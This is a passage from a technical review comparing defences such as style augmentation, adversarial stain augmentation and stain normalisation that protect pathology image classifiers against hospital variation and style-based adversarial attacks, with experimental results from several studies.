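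Their other task was to detect breast cancer in lymph nodes, using CAMELYON17-WILDS, a public collection of image patches from five hospitals. They trained a ResNet-50 on four hospitals and tested it on 85,054 patches from the fifth, whose images look the most different. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Training with painting styles gave an accuracy of 93.7% and photograph styles 92.3%, compared with 83.3% for stain augmentation, 83.1% for tissue styles and 63.1% for stain normalisation. The stain normalisation network still ranked the patches fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.859. Its accuracy was probably low because the new hospital's images had shifted its scores relative to the decision threshold. All the test patches came from only ten slides, so the results are less certain than they would be with 85,054 independent samples.

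Restyling took 1.08 seconds per image, compared with about 8 milliseconds for stain augmentation. At that rate, the 66,578 training tiles take about 20 hours, so Yamashita and colleagues restyled them in advance instead of drawing new styles during training. This adds time for the developer but not for the hospital, because the finished classifier processes new images without restyling them.

### How close the restyled test comes to an attack

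The restyled test set is the closest evidence on how these defences would handle a style attack. The painting-style network had a higher AUROC on restyled slides than the stain-augmented network had on untouched ones. Part of this advantage may come from training on images produced by AdaIN, which leaves its own traces, since the stain-based networks had no such training. But the tissue-style network was also trained on AdaIN's output, and its AUROC still fell by 0.111, so exposure to the algorithm is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the difference between the painting-style and tissue-style networks on the restyled slides was not statistically significant.

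The styles were random rather than chosen by an attacker, so the result reflects typical styles, not the worst ones. Averaging scores across each patient's tiles probably also reduced the effect. Patients had about 1,000 tiles each on average, and if every tile received its own random style, as in training, some styles would have raised the score and others lowered it. Much of this would have cancelled out. An attacker could shift every tile's score in the same direction.

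Style augmentation minimises average error during training, so a rare style has little influence on the network even if it causes a bad mistake. STRAP's training set had fewer tiles than there were paintings to take styles from, so some paintings were never used. The AUROC of 0.830 is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of how the network would perform against an attacker who chooses styles deliberately.

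### Why paintings might work better than tissue

Training on images restyled with paintings prepares a classifier for another hospital's slides better than training on images restyled with real tissue. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that this is because paintings cover a much wider range of colours and textures, while tissue images resemble one another. They cite earlier work in which an object detector trained on simulated scenes with random, unrealistic textures also worked on real images. Photograph styles gave an AUROC of 0.867 on the colorectal task, nearly as high as paintings, which fits this explanation.

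However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the tissue styles. They all came from the training institution, so they could hardly introduce the colours of the 18 other institutions. The unrealistic styles were more varied as well as less realistic, and tissue styles from many hospitals might have done better.

Stronger restyling raised the AUROC on the colorectal task, from 0.846 at α = 0.6 to 0.856 at α = 0.8 and 0.876 at α = 1. It should have lowered the AUROC if a wide range of styles destroyed texture that the diagnosis depends on. When the researchers filtered the test images, the painting-style network also reached its best AUROC with less fine detail than the stain-based networks did. A pathologist examined maps of the pixels that most influenced the painting-style network and concluded that it was detecting immune cells inside the tumour and dividing cells, both known signs of the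 genetic subtype. These signs depend largely on which cells are present and where, which restyling mostly preserves.

Other diagnoses may depend more on colour. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) reduced each tissue image to 37 colour statistics, with no information about position. A simple statistical model used these to separate cancer from normal tissue with an AUROC of 0.725. They attribute this to the greater amount of haematoxylin in cancerous tissue, though differences in how the images were collected could also contribute. If their explanation is right, the assumption that style carries no diagnostic information is false for oral cancer, and full restyling discards useful evidence.

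The AdaIN formula suggests which signs are most at risk. A nucleus that stands out from its surroundings should still stand out after restyling, but replacing a channel's mean removes differences that affect the image as a whole. On a CT slice of a lung with honeycombing, a channel that responds to small air spaces would have an unusually high mean. AdaIN would replace this with the mean from a painting, but the image would still be labelled as showing scarring. STRAP's results on tissue slides may therefore not hold for radiology. Yamashita and colleagues tested only pathology and named radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology as fields for further study.

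### Styles closer to real slides

Some methods change the image less. *StyPath* (Cicalese, Mobiny and colleagues, 2020) borrows styles from other images in the training set. The task was to recognise antibody-mediated rejection of kidney transplants in 1,503 images of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, from 86 biopsies. StyPath uses the Gram-matrix method but starts from the content image instead of random noise, and it needed only 100 adjustments, or 1.84 seconds, per image. A kidney pathologist helped set the balance between content and style by looking at samples.

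StyPath adds the restyled images to the originals instead of replacing them, so the network still trained on real texture. The network's error fell from 14.8% to 11.5% with 300 restyled images per class, and adding 10,000 per class gave no further improvement. StyPath picks styles without regard to diagnosis, so a healthy glomerulus may be given the look of a rejected one and still be labelled healthy. With mild restyling, this evidently did no net harm. But one laboratory stained all the biopsies over two years, so the experiment doesn't show whether StyPath helps at another hospital, let alone against an attack.

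Stain augmentation changes only the dyes. Software estimates how much haematoxylin and eosin each pixel contains and alters each amount by the formula

new amount = a × old amount + b

with the same random a and b for the whole image. It then converts the result back into an ordinary colour image. Because this recolours pixels without moving them, it can't distort a nucleus as style transfer can. It also can't produce colours far outside the chosen range, which may be why the stain-augmented network in the STRAP experiment lost so much on slides restyled with photographs. A wider range is no guarantee of improvement. In Hua and Zhou's experiments, letting a vary by 20% instead of 5%, with similarly larger changes in b, left the AUROC at 0.894.

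The benefit can nevertheless be large when only the hospital changes. In *Mapping cell-to-tissue graphs across human placenta histology whole slide images*, Vanea, Džigurski and colleagues (2024) trained a network to sort placenta cells into 11 types. They trained it on slides from one institute and tested it on slides from two others, repeating this with each of the three institutes as the training source. With augmentation, the average AUROC was 0.969 at the training institute and 0.841 at the others. Without it, the figures were 0.972 and 0.690. Augmentation therefore barely changed performance at the training institute and prevented about half of the drop at the others. Stain changes were only one part of the augmentation that Vanea and colleagues switched off, so the improvement can't all be attributed to them.

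### Mixing styles inside the network

MixStyle needs neither style images nor a decoder. During training, it takes the feature maps of two images in the same batch and gives the first image a blend of both images' statistics:

mixed mean = λ × m_1 + (1 − λ) × m_2

mixed spread = λ × s_1 + (1 − λ) × s_2

output = mixed spread × (x − m_1) / s_1 + mixed mean

m_1 and s_1 are the mean and spread of a channel in the first image, m_2 and s_2 are those in the second, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the earlier AdaIN example, the means were 2 and 5 and the spreads were 1 and 3. With λ = 0.5, the mixed mean is 3.5 and the mixed spread is 2, so a value of 3 becomes 5.5. AdaIN gave the same result at α = 0.5 because the two formulas are equivalent when α = 1 − λ. With MixStyle, the classifier continues with the changed features instead of turning them back into a picture, and the developer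 switches MixStyle off after training.

This means MixStyle needs little computation, but it also limits the range of styles in training. A mixed mean always lies between the means of two training images, so MixStyle never produces a channel statistic more extreme than those already in the data, though an attacker can.

Hua and Zhou compared MixStyle with other methods on 1,224 images of oral tissue. They divided the images into five groups and recoloured each differently, for example paler or with more eosin, to imitate five hospitals. They trained a ResNet-18 on four groups and tested it on the fifth. MixStyle had an average AUROC of 0.883, slightly below the 0.894 of a baseline that used light stain augmentation. On the palest group, the hardest for most methods, MixStyle reached 0.848 and the baseline 0.869. MixStyle did better than the baseline when the magnification changed between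 training and test, with 0.645 against 0.616, but neither result is good enough for clinical use.

Developers still use MixStyle. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Histopathology Segmentation for Resource-Constrained Healthcare Systems* (Mahmood, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact network that outlines colorectal tissue and has MixStyle built in. The headline scores are for the complete network, so they don't show whether MixStyle itself helps.

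### Penalising different answers for the same tissue

Ordinary augmentation shows the network a recoloured image and its diagnosis, but never compares the network's answer with the one it gives for the original. Stability training makes this comparison part of the error:

total error = error on the original + w × difference between the outputs for the original and the altered copy

The weight w sets how much consistency matters. The difference is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. If the network gives cancer a probability of 0.9 in the original and 0.6 in the copy, the divergence is about 0.23 (using natural logarithms), even though cancer is the more likely answer in both.

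Miranda Ruiz, Lahrmann and colleagues (2023), in *CNN stability training improves robustness to scanner and IHC-based image variability*, tested this kind of training on slides of the cervix. The network decided whether each small tile showed epithelium, the tissue's surface layer. They trained it on 114 slides from one scanner, randomly changing the colour, contrast, brightness and, in most versions, blur. They then scanned the same glass test slides on two other scanners. Because the tissue was identical, this is an unusually clean test of unintended style change.

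The table shows results for the network trained without altered copies and for the best of several trained versions of each method, chosen by AUROC over all test sets combined.

| Test slides | No altered copies | Ordinary augmentation | Stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanner | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Second scanner (XR) | 0.928 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
| Third scanner (S360) | 0.905 | 0.940 | 0.961 |
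| Same scanner, out of focus | 0.919 | 0.916 | 0.918 |

Stability training recovered most of the performance the network had lost on the new scanners. Miranda Ruiz and colleagues report slightly larger gains, with AUROCs of up to 0.968 and 0.962, but they picked the best version separately for each test set, whereas a hospital would have to choose one version before seeing the results. The method also doubles the computing time for training, and w must be chosen carefully, because a network that gave every image the same answer would be perfectly consistent. When the researchers raised w from 10 to 100, the AUROC on the second scanner fell to 0.927, just below that of the network trained without altered copies.

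In the oral-cancer experiments, penalising inconsistent outputs also helped more than random mixing. Hua and Zhou's method, SICA, combines MixStyle with a penalty for different outputs under two random stainings and a term that aligns the features of each class across hospitals. When they tested the parts separately, MixStyle raised the AUROC from 0.896 to only 0.898, while the consistency penalty raised it to 0.912. In the main comparison, SICA reached 0.906 against the baseline's 0.894, but the difference was not statistically conclusive. Applying SICA to the features of Phikon, a large network pretrained on pathology images, produced a similar gain, from 0.923 to 0.934.

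All of these gains came from tests on simulated hospitals. When Hua and Zhou tested their networks on 1,264 images of 150 patients from other institutions, the results were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.580 for the baseline and 0.502 for SICA. They attribute this mainly to the higher magnification of the new images, which recolouring in training could not have prepared the networks for. An attacker who changes only colour can't exploit this weakness, but the result shows that success on simulated colour changes doesn't prove general robustness.

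### Pixel attacks on networks trained with paintings

Training on images restyled with paintings may also help against attacks that it was not designed for. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, using photographs mostly of German streets and segmentation networks, which label every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. They used AdaIN to give the training photographs the styles of paintings. In some versions they applied one style to the whole photograph, and in others they divided it into 4 to 32 irregular cells and gave each cell its own style, so that texture changed abruptly at places unrelated to the objects.

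They attacked the trained networks with the fast gradient sign method, which adds noise to an image in a single step. To adjust for differences in normal performance, they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean photographs. Training on restyled photographs raised this ratio by up to 58% when the attacker wanted any error and up to 61% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class.

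The CNN trained with one style per photograph did not beat the CNN trained on ordinary photographs. Only the versions trained with several styles per image did. This matters for medicine because STRAP also uses one style per image. The CNNs that did best under attack were trained with only a quarter or half of the cells restyled, although restyling all of them made the networks rely more on shape. Less dependence on texture therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement.

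The attack was also weak, because it took a single step, which often misses changes that a longer search would find. Hamscher and colleagues did not try an attack that changes style. Their results suggest that restyling can make some pixel noise less effective, but don't show how well a network would withstand a determined attacker.

Full restyling also reduced the networks' performance on ordinary photographs, while restyling up to half of the cells left it nearly unchanged. Another advantage of partial restyling for a medical classifier is that every training image keeps some of its original texture. Tests on street scenes can't establish whether enough texture would remain to recognise a disease.

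## Training on the worst-case style

Random restyling prepares a classifier for typical styles, but an attacker needs only one style that causes an error. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the alteration to each training image that most increases the current network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. Most studies use pixel noise as the alteration. The evidence on style comes from attacks on photographs and faces, and from one test of domain shift between hospitals. Nobody appears to have trained a medical classifier on worst-case styles and then attacked it with a new style.

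### The two loops

The developer chooses the network's parameters to

minimise the average, over images x, of [the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of error(x altered by δ, diagnosis of x)]

The inner loop searches for the maximum while keeping the network fixed. It usually starts from a small random change, computes how the error depends on each quantity it may alter, and takes a step in the direction that raises the error. It repeats this a few times, moving back to the nearest allowed change if a step leaves the budget. The outer loop handles the minimum through ordinary training on the altered image with its original diagnosis. Each update to the network also changes its weaknesses, so the search starts again for the next batch of images.

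Style augmentation has the same outer loop but averages the loss over styles instead of taking the maximum. In the earlier example with ten lightings, random augmentation uses the one harmful lighting for about one copy in ten, while a successful search for the worst style uses it for every copy.

The search follows the slope of the error from one starting point, so it finds a bad style change but not necessarily the worst one, and training doesn't guarantee protection against the changes it missed. Each search step also takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so a five-step search makes training roughly six times slower.

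The formula does not specify what δ changes. If δ is a number added to each pixel, the network is trained against pixel noise. But δ can also change the means and spreads of feature channels, as AdaIN does, or a physical quantity such as the colour of a dye. The developer's choice largely determines which attacks the network learns to withstand.

### Pixel training does not carry over to style

Training against pixel noise gives little protection against a change of style. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, showed this with photographs. Their attack passes a photograph through the first layers of a fixed network and alters each feature channel by the formula

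new value = a × (x − m) + b × m

where m is the channel's mean, a changes its spread and b changes its mean. A search chooses a and b for every channel so that the classifier errs. If the budget allows factors of up to 1.5, both must lie between 0.67 and 1.5. In a channel with mean 2, a value of 3 can then rise to 1.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.5.

A decoder turns the altered features back into a photograph. Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of images from the same class, combining the content of one with the style of the other, so that it would produce the kind of variation found within a class. They also described a second version of the attack, which is limited to blends of the styles of a few chosen images.

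The style attack was then tested on networks that other researchers had hardened against pixel noise. One ImageNet network classified 61.25% of the original photographs correctly, 12.50% under a pixel attack and 1.25% under the style attack. Its accuracy was 64.00% when the photographs went through the decoder without a style change, so the decoder alone did not cause the errors.

The altered photographs far exceeded any usual pixel budget. In the four examples that Xu and colleagues printed, the most altered pixel changed by 121 to 192 grey levels out of 255. People still found such images fairly natural. The researchers showed 110 participants pairs of original and altered photographs for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Participants chose the altered one 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. Those images were made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50,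 and fooling a hardened network may take more visible changes.

Xu and colleagues also tried training on the style attack. Training on pixel noise reduced the success of pixel attacks by 55% but did not help against the style attack. Training on the style attack reduced its success by 27% and that of a simpler hue-and-saturation attack by 13%, but did not help against pixel noise. They called this study preliminary and suspected that training against style changes might be inherently harder.

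These results are now old and concern photographs of everyday objects, but two later studies had similar findings. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50 hardened against changes of up to 4 grey levels, which a public ranking listed as the most robust of its type. They used three attacks that recolour photographs and three that alter them with an image generator, and collected about 7,000 adversarial images.

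However, when 346 participants in that study rated real and altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), none of the six attacks produced images rated about as real as the originals. An attack on a medical classifier doesn't have to be invisible, but a scan that looks edited may make the clinician suspicious.

In the most recent test, *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked face recognition networks by using an image generator to change features such as age, pose and lighting. Pixel-based training changed the networks' accuracy under this attack by only about one percentage point in either direction. Age and pose are not style in the sense used for medical images, so the result is better evidence for the general point about pixel training than for the size of the effect on scans.

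Training on the edits themselves helped. For a ResNet on one set of faces, accuracy under a medium-strength attack rose from 70.8% to 84.3%, and accuracy on unaltered faces rose from 99.1% to 99.5%. Shapira and colleagues used only three search steps in training but thirty in the test, so training with a weak search can still prepare a network for a stronger one. The training, which also included some pixel noise, improved accuracy against a different editing attack too, from 33.8% to 47.2% at the largest budget. Each training run took about four days on eight graphics processors, after a one-time preparation of about nine processor-days.

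### What pixel training achieves on medical images

Pixel-based training can be very effective against the noise it was designed for. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2025) tests it on microscope images of brain tumours from 303 patients. Many of the small image patches come from the same slide and the same patient, and the paper's method, HSAT, uses these relationships. The inner loop adds noise of up to 8 grey levels to make a patch's features differ as much as possible from those of related patches. The outer loop trains the network to make these features similar again. To classify a new patch, the program compares its features with those of training patches whose diagnosis is known.

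The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with and without adversarial examples. The attack used ten search steps and the same budget as training.

| | Unaltered images | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, training without attacks | 83.10% | 5.52% |
| Patches, HSAT | 66.43% | 57.18% |
| Patients, training without attacks | 90.00% | 3.33% |
| Patients, HSAT | 76.67% | 76.67% |

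Among the 60 patients in the test set, HSAT raised the number of correct diagnoses under attack from 2 to 46, but lowered the number without an attack from 54 to 46. Malik and colleagues call this loss an expected trade-off. A simpler version of their method that ignored slides and patients had a larger loss, classifying only 44.84% of unaltered patches correctly.

The HSAT experiments included no style attack. Evidence from photographs and faces suggests that HSAT would offer little protection against one, but nobody has measured this on tumour images. The attack used in the experiments also aimed to change the features as much as possible, which is not quite the same as aiming for a wrong diagnosis.

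Some medical researchers use the term adversarial training for methods that don't search for the worst-case change to each image. Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, split an image into mathematical components from coarse to fine and removed the finest ones. This is closer to changing the texture than adding noise is. On lung X-rays, a strong version reduced one network's accuracy to 53.97%. They then added images altered this way to the training data for tissue slides and reported encouraging results. But the procedure removes the same components regardless of the network's output, so the defence resembles ordinary augmentation more than training on the worst case.

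### Style inside a pixel budget

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) uses style to make better pixel noise for training, rather than to defend against style attacks as its title suggests. For each training image, the method picks a target image from another class and computes noise that moves the original towards the target in style (measured by Gram matrices), content and the class that the network assigns. The noise is computed in a single step and may change no pixel by more than 8 grey levels. Training then pulls the features of the original and altered images together and pushes those of the target image away.

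On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the resulting network correctly classified 93.3% of unaltered images and 78.5% of images under a 100-step pixel attack. A network with standard adversarial training scored 85.7% and 44.8%. Style information therefore seems to have made the training noise more useful, but high scores on standard attacks can be misleading, as the later section on informed attackers explains.

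None of this training prepares the network for unrestricted restyling. The photographs printed by Xu and colleagues contained pixel changes 15 to 24 times the limit of 8 grey levels. Within that limit, noise can push a network's style measurements towards those of another image, but it can't give a pale slide a strong pink stain.

Naseer and colleagues did test ordinary changes in appearance, without an attacker. The table compares three networks.

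| | Ordinary training | TRADES (pixel training) | Stylised defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 93.7% | 80.6% | 92.1% |
| Contrast | 92.1% | 43.1% | 88.9% |
| Colour saturation | 93.3% | 81.5% | 91.4% |

The stylised defence did much better than TRADES, a widely used form of pixel-based training, but slightly worse than ordinary training on all three changes. Its advantage over ordinary training came mainly from images with added noise, JPEG compression or one of the five kinds of blur tested, while ordinary training did better on the other four kinds of blur. The contrast result for TRADES matters most for medicine, because it shows that training a network to resist pixel noise can make it much more sensitive to changes in contrast, which scanners and software produce every day.

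### Searching for the worst dye

Tissue slides have a more natural set of changes to search, because their colour comes mostly from two dyes. In *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, a short paper from May 2026, Mingi Hong proposes calibrated adversarial stain augmentation (CASA), which searches directly over the colour and amount of those dyes.

It uses the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how dye absorbs light. For each of the red, green and blue channels, the light that reaches the camera is

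I = I_0 × exp(−(w_H × h_H + w_E × h_E))

I_0 is the light from the lamp. h_H and h_E are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at a given point, and w_H and w_E describe how strongly each dye absorbs light in a given colour channel. Each dye's three absorption values, one per channel, form a direction in colour space. An existing method estimates these directions and the dye amounts from the image.

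The inner loop then tilts the direction of each dye, which changes its hue, and multiplies its amount by 1 + δ. Suppose haematoxylin alone absorbs half of the green light at one point in the tile. With 50% more dye, 0.5^1.5, or about 35%, of the light gets through. With half the dye, about 71% does. After five steps towards a higher error, the algorithm recomputes the tile with the new dyes, and the network trains on the result. As with random stain augmentation, the tissue's position in the image doesn't change.

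### A budget measured from hospital data

Most developers set the budget by hand, but Hong measures it on 1,000 images from the training hospitals. For each image, the method computes the angle between the image's dye directions and the average directions, and compares the image's near-maximum dye amounts (the 99th percentile) with the average. It aims to choose budgets that cover 95% of the population these images come from.

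Because 1,000 images are only a sample, the 95th percentile in the sample may be too low. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality supplies a safety margin. It concerns the largest gap, at any value, between the share of the sample below that value and the true share in the population:

probability(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Hong allows a total failure probability of β = 0.05 and divides it equally between the two budgets. Setting the right-hand side to β/2 and solving for ε gives

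ε = √(ln(4/β) / (2n)) = √(ln 80 / 2000) = √(4.382 / 2000) ≈ 0.047

The method therefore sets the budget at the 0.95 + 0.047 = 0.997 quantile of the sample, a value that about three of the 1,000 images exceed. The budget is 20.2° for dye direction and 0.987 for dye amount.

A budget of 0.987 is large enough to let the search reduce a dye to 1.3% of its original amount or nearly double it. At a point where 50% of the green light originally got through, the search could change that to anything from about 25% to 99%. With almost no haematoxylin, the nuclei would be hard to see, and a pathologist might no longer be able to make the diagnosis in the training label. The budget may be this large because the measurement does not separate staining from tissue content. A tile with few nuclei contains little haematoxylin even if the laboratory stained it perfectly. Hong does not report having pathologists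 read the altered tiles.

The statistical guarantee also does not extend to new hospitals, although Hong concludes that each stain parameter of a new hospital falls within its budget with at least 95% confidence. The inequality assumes independent draws from the population in question, but the 1,000 images came from three hospitals. Images from one hospital share its reagents and scanners, so another hundred of them add little information about a new hospital.

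If each hospital counts as one draw, n is 3 and the correction becomes √(4.382 / 6) ≈ 0.855. The required quantile would then be 1.805, which is impossible because a quantile level can't exceed 1. Bringing it down to 1 with this inequality would take 877 independently chosen hospitals. A sharper calculation requires only that the largest of n deviations exceed the true 95th percentile with probability 97.5%. This means 0.95^n must be at most 0.025, which takes 72 hospitals.

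Even for new images from the same three hospitals, the guarantee covers dye direction and dye amount separately. Up to 5% of images may exceed the direction budget and a different 5% may exceed the amount budget, so only 90% are guaranteed to be within both.

### The result at a new hospital

CASA did well in its main test despite these problems. Hong trained a DenseNet-121 on images from three of the five hospitals in CAMELYON17-WILDS, the collection used in the STRAP experiments, and kept the fourth hospital for validation and the fifth for testing. The table gives the average and spread over five training runs. The last column shows accuracy on the group of test images each method handled worst.

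| Training method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CASA | 93.9 ± 1.6% | 84.9 ± 0.9% |
| Strong random stain changes | 88.4 ± 7.3% | 76.1 ± 13.5% |
| Random stain changes with normalisation | 85.2 ± 6.7% | 57.6 ± 21.3% |
| Light random stain changes | 80.4 ± 6.6% | 66.1 ± 10.3% |
| Stain normalisation | 78.0 ± 14.7% | 46.0 ± 17.5% |
| Search for the most helpful dyes | 71.4 ± 12.7% | 43.2 ± 14.5% |
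| Domain-adversarial training | 69.8 ± 4.1% | 53.1 ± 5.8% |
| Generic adversarial style | 64.8 ± 9.8% | 46.8 ± 9.3% |
| Ordinary training | 63.9 ± 11.3% | 36.1 ± 9.4% |
| AdvST | 56.4 ± 7.1% | 31.7 ± 14.9% |

"Generic adversarial style", developed for street scenes, searches over feature statistics. AdvST searches over hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Both look for harmful styles, as CASA does, but without modelling the dyes. Neither clearly improved on ordinary training. The search for the most helpful dyes uses the same dye parameters as CASA but lowers the error instead of raising it, and it scored 22.5 points lower than CASA. This is the best evidence in the paper that searching for harmful changes helps beyond the choice of dyes.

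CASA's lead of 5.5 points over strong random stain changes is less certain. The random method's results varied a lot between runs, and if the spreads are standard deviations, the lead is only about 1.6 times its standard error. With five runs per method, chance could explain it. Chance could also explain why AdvST appeared to do worse than ordinary training. CASA's consistency between runs is more convincing than its lead in average accuracy.

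Domain-adversarial training is a different method with a similar name. A second network is trained to predict which hospital an image came from, and the classifier learns features that make this difficult. An older comparison, *Domain-adversarial neural networks to address the appearance variability of histopathology images* (2017), also found random colour augmentation to be the best single method on both of its test sets, though combining it with domain-adversarial training worked better still. Stain normalisation did worse than no correction in that study but beat ordinary training in Hong's experiment, so its ranking evidently depends on the data.

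No independent replication of CASA seems to have appeared by October 2026. One author ran all ten methods on one collection with one test hospital, and developers usually know how to tune their own method better than the ones they compare it with. Someone also has to decide that the budget should cover 95% of the population instead of 80%, although Hong claims it needs no manual tuning.

The test also used images from a hospital rather than an attacker. Hong doesn't report the network's accuracy under CASA's own inner search, which would have been a simple first test of its resistance. An attacker could exceed the budget, or stay within it and search for more than five steps. They could also change something that two dyes can't describe, such as grain or sharpness, and CASA offers no obvious protection against that. X-rays and skin photographs have no dyes to search over.

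### Why random paintings can beat a search

Hong concludes that adversarial augmentation helps only if it models the stain. This seems hard to reconcile with STRAP, which used random painting styles and reached 93.7% accuracy on the same hospital collection, almost the same as CASA. Painting styles are even less related to dyes than AdvST's colour and contrast changes are.

One possible explanation is that thousands of paintings force the network to cope with very different colours and textures, while a search that starts near the original image and takes a few steps may keep finding the same weakness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers some support from outside medicine. Networks trained on attacks in one colour scheme were easier to fool in two others. Adding a second scheme helped, but every network still did worse on a third scheme absent from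 training. When both colours and shapes were new, the network with the most varied training outperformed the others by 18%.

Training on varied styles may help against other kinds of attack. Hamscher and colleagues also trained transformers, a newer type of network, on restyled street scenes. Under a single-step pixel attack, the transformers' accuracy fell to about 80% of its normal level, then hardly changed as the noise grew stronger.

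Another explanation is that the labels may no longer match the altered images. A search with a large budget tends to remove the evidence for the diagnosis, because doing so is an effective way to raise the classifier's error. The network then learns to report a tumour in images that no longer show one. A random painting may also hide evidence, but it isn't chosen to do so. A model of the dyes should reduce this risk by keeping the tissue structure intact, though CASA lets the amount of dye vary enough to bring back some of the risk.

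The two experiments also differ in ways unrelated to style. Yamashita and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on data from four hospitals, whereas Hong trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch on data from three. Neither compared their method with the other's, so the similar scores don't show that the methods are equally good. A fair comparison would require training the same network separately with random paintings, random dyes, worst-case dyes and a worst-case choice of paintings, then testing each version on data from a new hospital and against a style attack.

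### Choosing a budget for an attacker

A budget based on hospital data reflects how much slides normally vary, but an attacker's limit is the largest change after which a clinician would still give the same diagnosis. That limit may be wider or narrower than natural variation. Pathologists can read many slides whose colours no hospital would normally produce, but a small shift in hue may hide the blue-white veil of a melanoma.

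Xu and colleagues measured how style changes to photographs affected both a network's accuracy and viewers' preferences. When the channel statistics were scaled by factors of up to 1.2, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 23% of the images correctly, and viewers preferred the altered photograph to the original 38% of the time. At 1.5, the network's accuracy fell to 5%, while viewers preferred the altered version 36% of the time. An attacker could therefore use the larger factor to cause many more errors with little effect on viewers' preferences. Making the same comparison for medical images would require clinicians to make a diagnosis from each altered image.

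A larger training budget is not always better. Shapira and colleagues trained with their largest budget, which made it substantially harder for people to recognise the same person. Against attacks of that size, the trained ResNet gained 11.2 points on one set of faces but only 0.7 on the other. Against attacks half as large, the gains were 7.9 and 9.0 points respectively.

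## Cleaning the image before classification

A hospital that buys its diagnostic software usually can't retrain it, but it can clean each image before classification. Stain normalisation recolours tissue slides to match a reference, denoising removes random-looking changes, and purification partly rebuilds the image with a generative model. The evidence for stain normalisation comes from ordinary differences between laboratories, the evidence for denoising from pixel noise on medical images, and the evidence for purification from attacks on photographs. Only one of the purification experiments, which used recoloured photographs, comes close to testing style changes.

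### Stain normalisation

Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues (2009), in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*, introduced one of the standard procedures. The input is a colour image of a slide stained with haematoxylin and eosin. The method converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel to optical density:

optical density = −log10(I)

I is the share of the light that gets through in that colour channel. Clear glass has a density of 0, and a spot that lets through 10% has a density of 1. Twice as much dye gives twice the density, and where two dyes overlap, their densities add up. Macenko and colleagues call each dye's direction in colour space, which CASA tilts in its search, the stain vector. The method finds both stain vectors from the image alone and then recolours it:

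1. Discard pixels with a density below 0.15, which let through more than about 71% of the light and contain hardly any dye.
2. Find the plane through the origin that best fits the remaining pixels. If the slide contains only two dyes, every pixel is a mixture of their vectors and lies in that plane.
3. Project the pixels onto the plane and measure the angle of each one. Nearly pure haematoxylin lies at one end of the range and nearly pure eosin at the other.
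4. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles as the two stain vectors. The most extreme angles would be too sensitive to noise.
5. Calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains.
6. Scale the amounts of each dye so that their 99th percentile matches a common value.
7. Recombine the scaled amounts with the reference slide's stain vectors.

The output shows the same tissue in the reference colours.

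This procedure should undo an attack that changes only the amount or hue of a dye. If an attacker adds 50% more haematoxylin to a slide, a spot that let through 50% of the green light (a density of 0.301) now lets through 35% (0.452). The 99th percentile of the haematoxylin amounts also rises by half, so step 6 divides all the amounts by 1.5 and the spot returns to 0.301. If the attacker changes the hue of a dye, the procedure finds the new stain vector and replaces it with the reference one.

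The method can't fully remove a change of white balance. For example, multiplying the green channel by 0.8 adds 0.097 to the green density of every pixel, including bare glass, and no mixture of the two dyes has that effect.

The correction also depends on the estimated stain vectors. If nuclei make up less than 1% of a tile's stained pixels, the percentile used to find haematoxylin falls among the pink pixels, and the method treats a shade of eosin as haematoxylin. An attacker could exploit the same rule with an oddly coloured patch. In a tile of 256 × 256 pixels, a 26 × 26 patch covers just over 1% of the area, which may be enough to set a stain vector for the whole tile. These failures follow from the algorithm, but Macenko and colleagues did not test them. They report sometimes inconsistent results on slides with three or more stains. Natural pigment doesn't fit a two-dye model either.

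In their own small test, they measured the shape and staining of cell nuclei on five slides of melanoma and seven of benign moles, and the two groups overlapped less after the correction. They did not test a CNN or an attack. In the hospital experiments described earlier, stain normalisation had mixed results.

Later versions aim to make the estimate more stable. *Appearance normalization for histology slides*, from the CISMM microscopy group at the University of North Carolina, describes one that uses prior information about the dyes. This should limit how much a small patch can shift the stain vectors, but a strong prior could also stop the method from adjusting to a real change of dye. García-Salmerón, García and colleagues (2025), in *Automated mitosis detection in stained histopathological images using Faster R-CNN*, used the Vahadane method, which splits the image into stain vectors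 and dye amounts, neither of which can be negative. During training they gave every image the reference stain vectors but also applied stain augmentation, scaling the dye amounts by up to 25% either way, which gives the network some exposure to imperfect normalisation. They report that these stain techniques improved generalisation across tumour types but made training longer.

Step 6 can remove diagnostic information, because the amount of dye in a pixel depends partly on the tissue. If cancerous tissue takes up more haematoxylin, as Hua and Zhou believe it does in oral cancer, scaling every slide to the same near-maximum weakens this sign of cancer.

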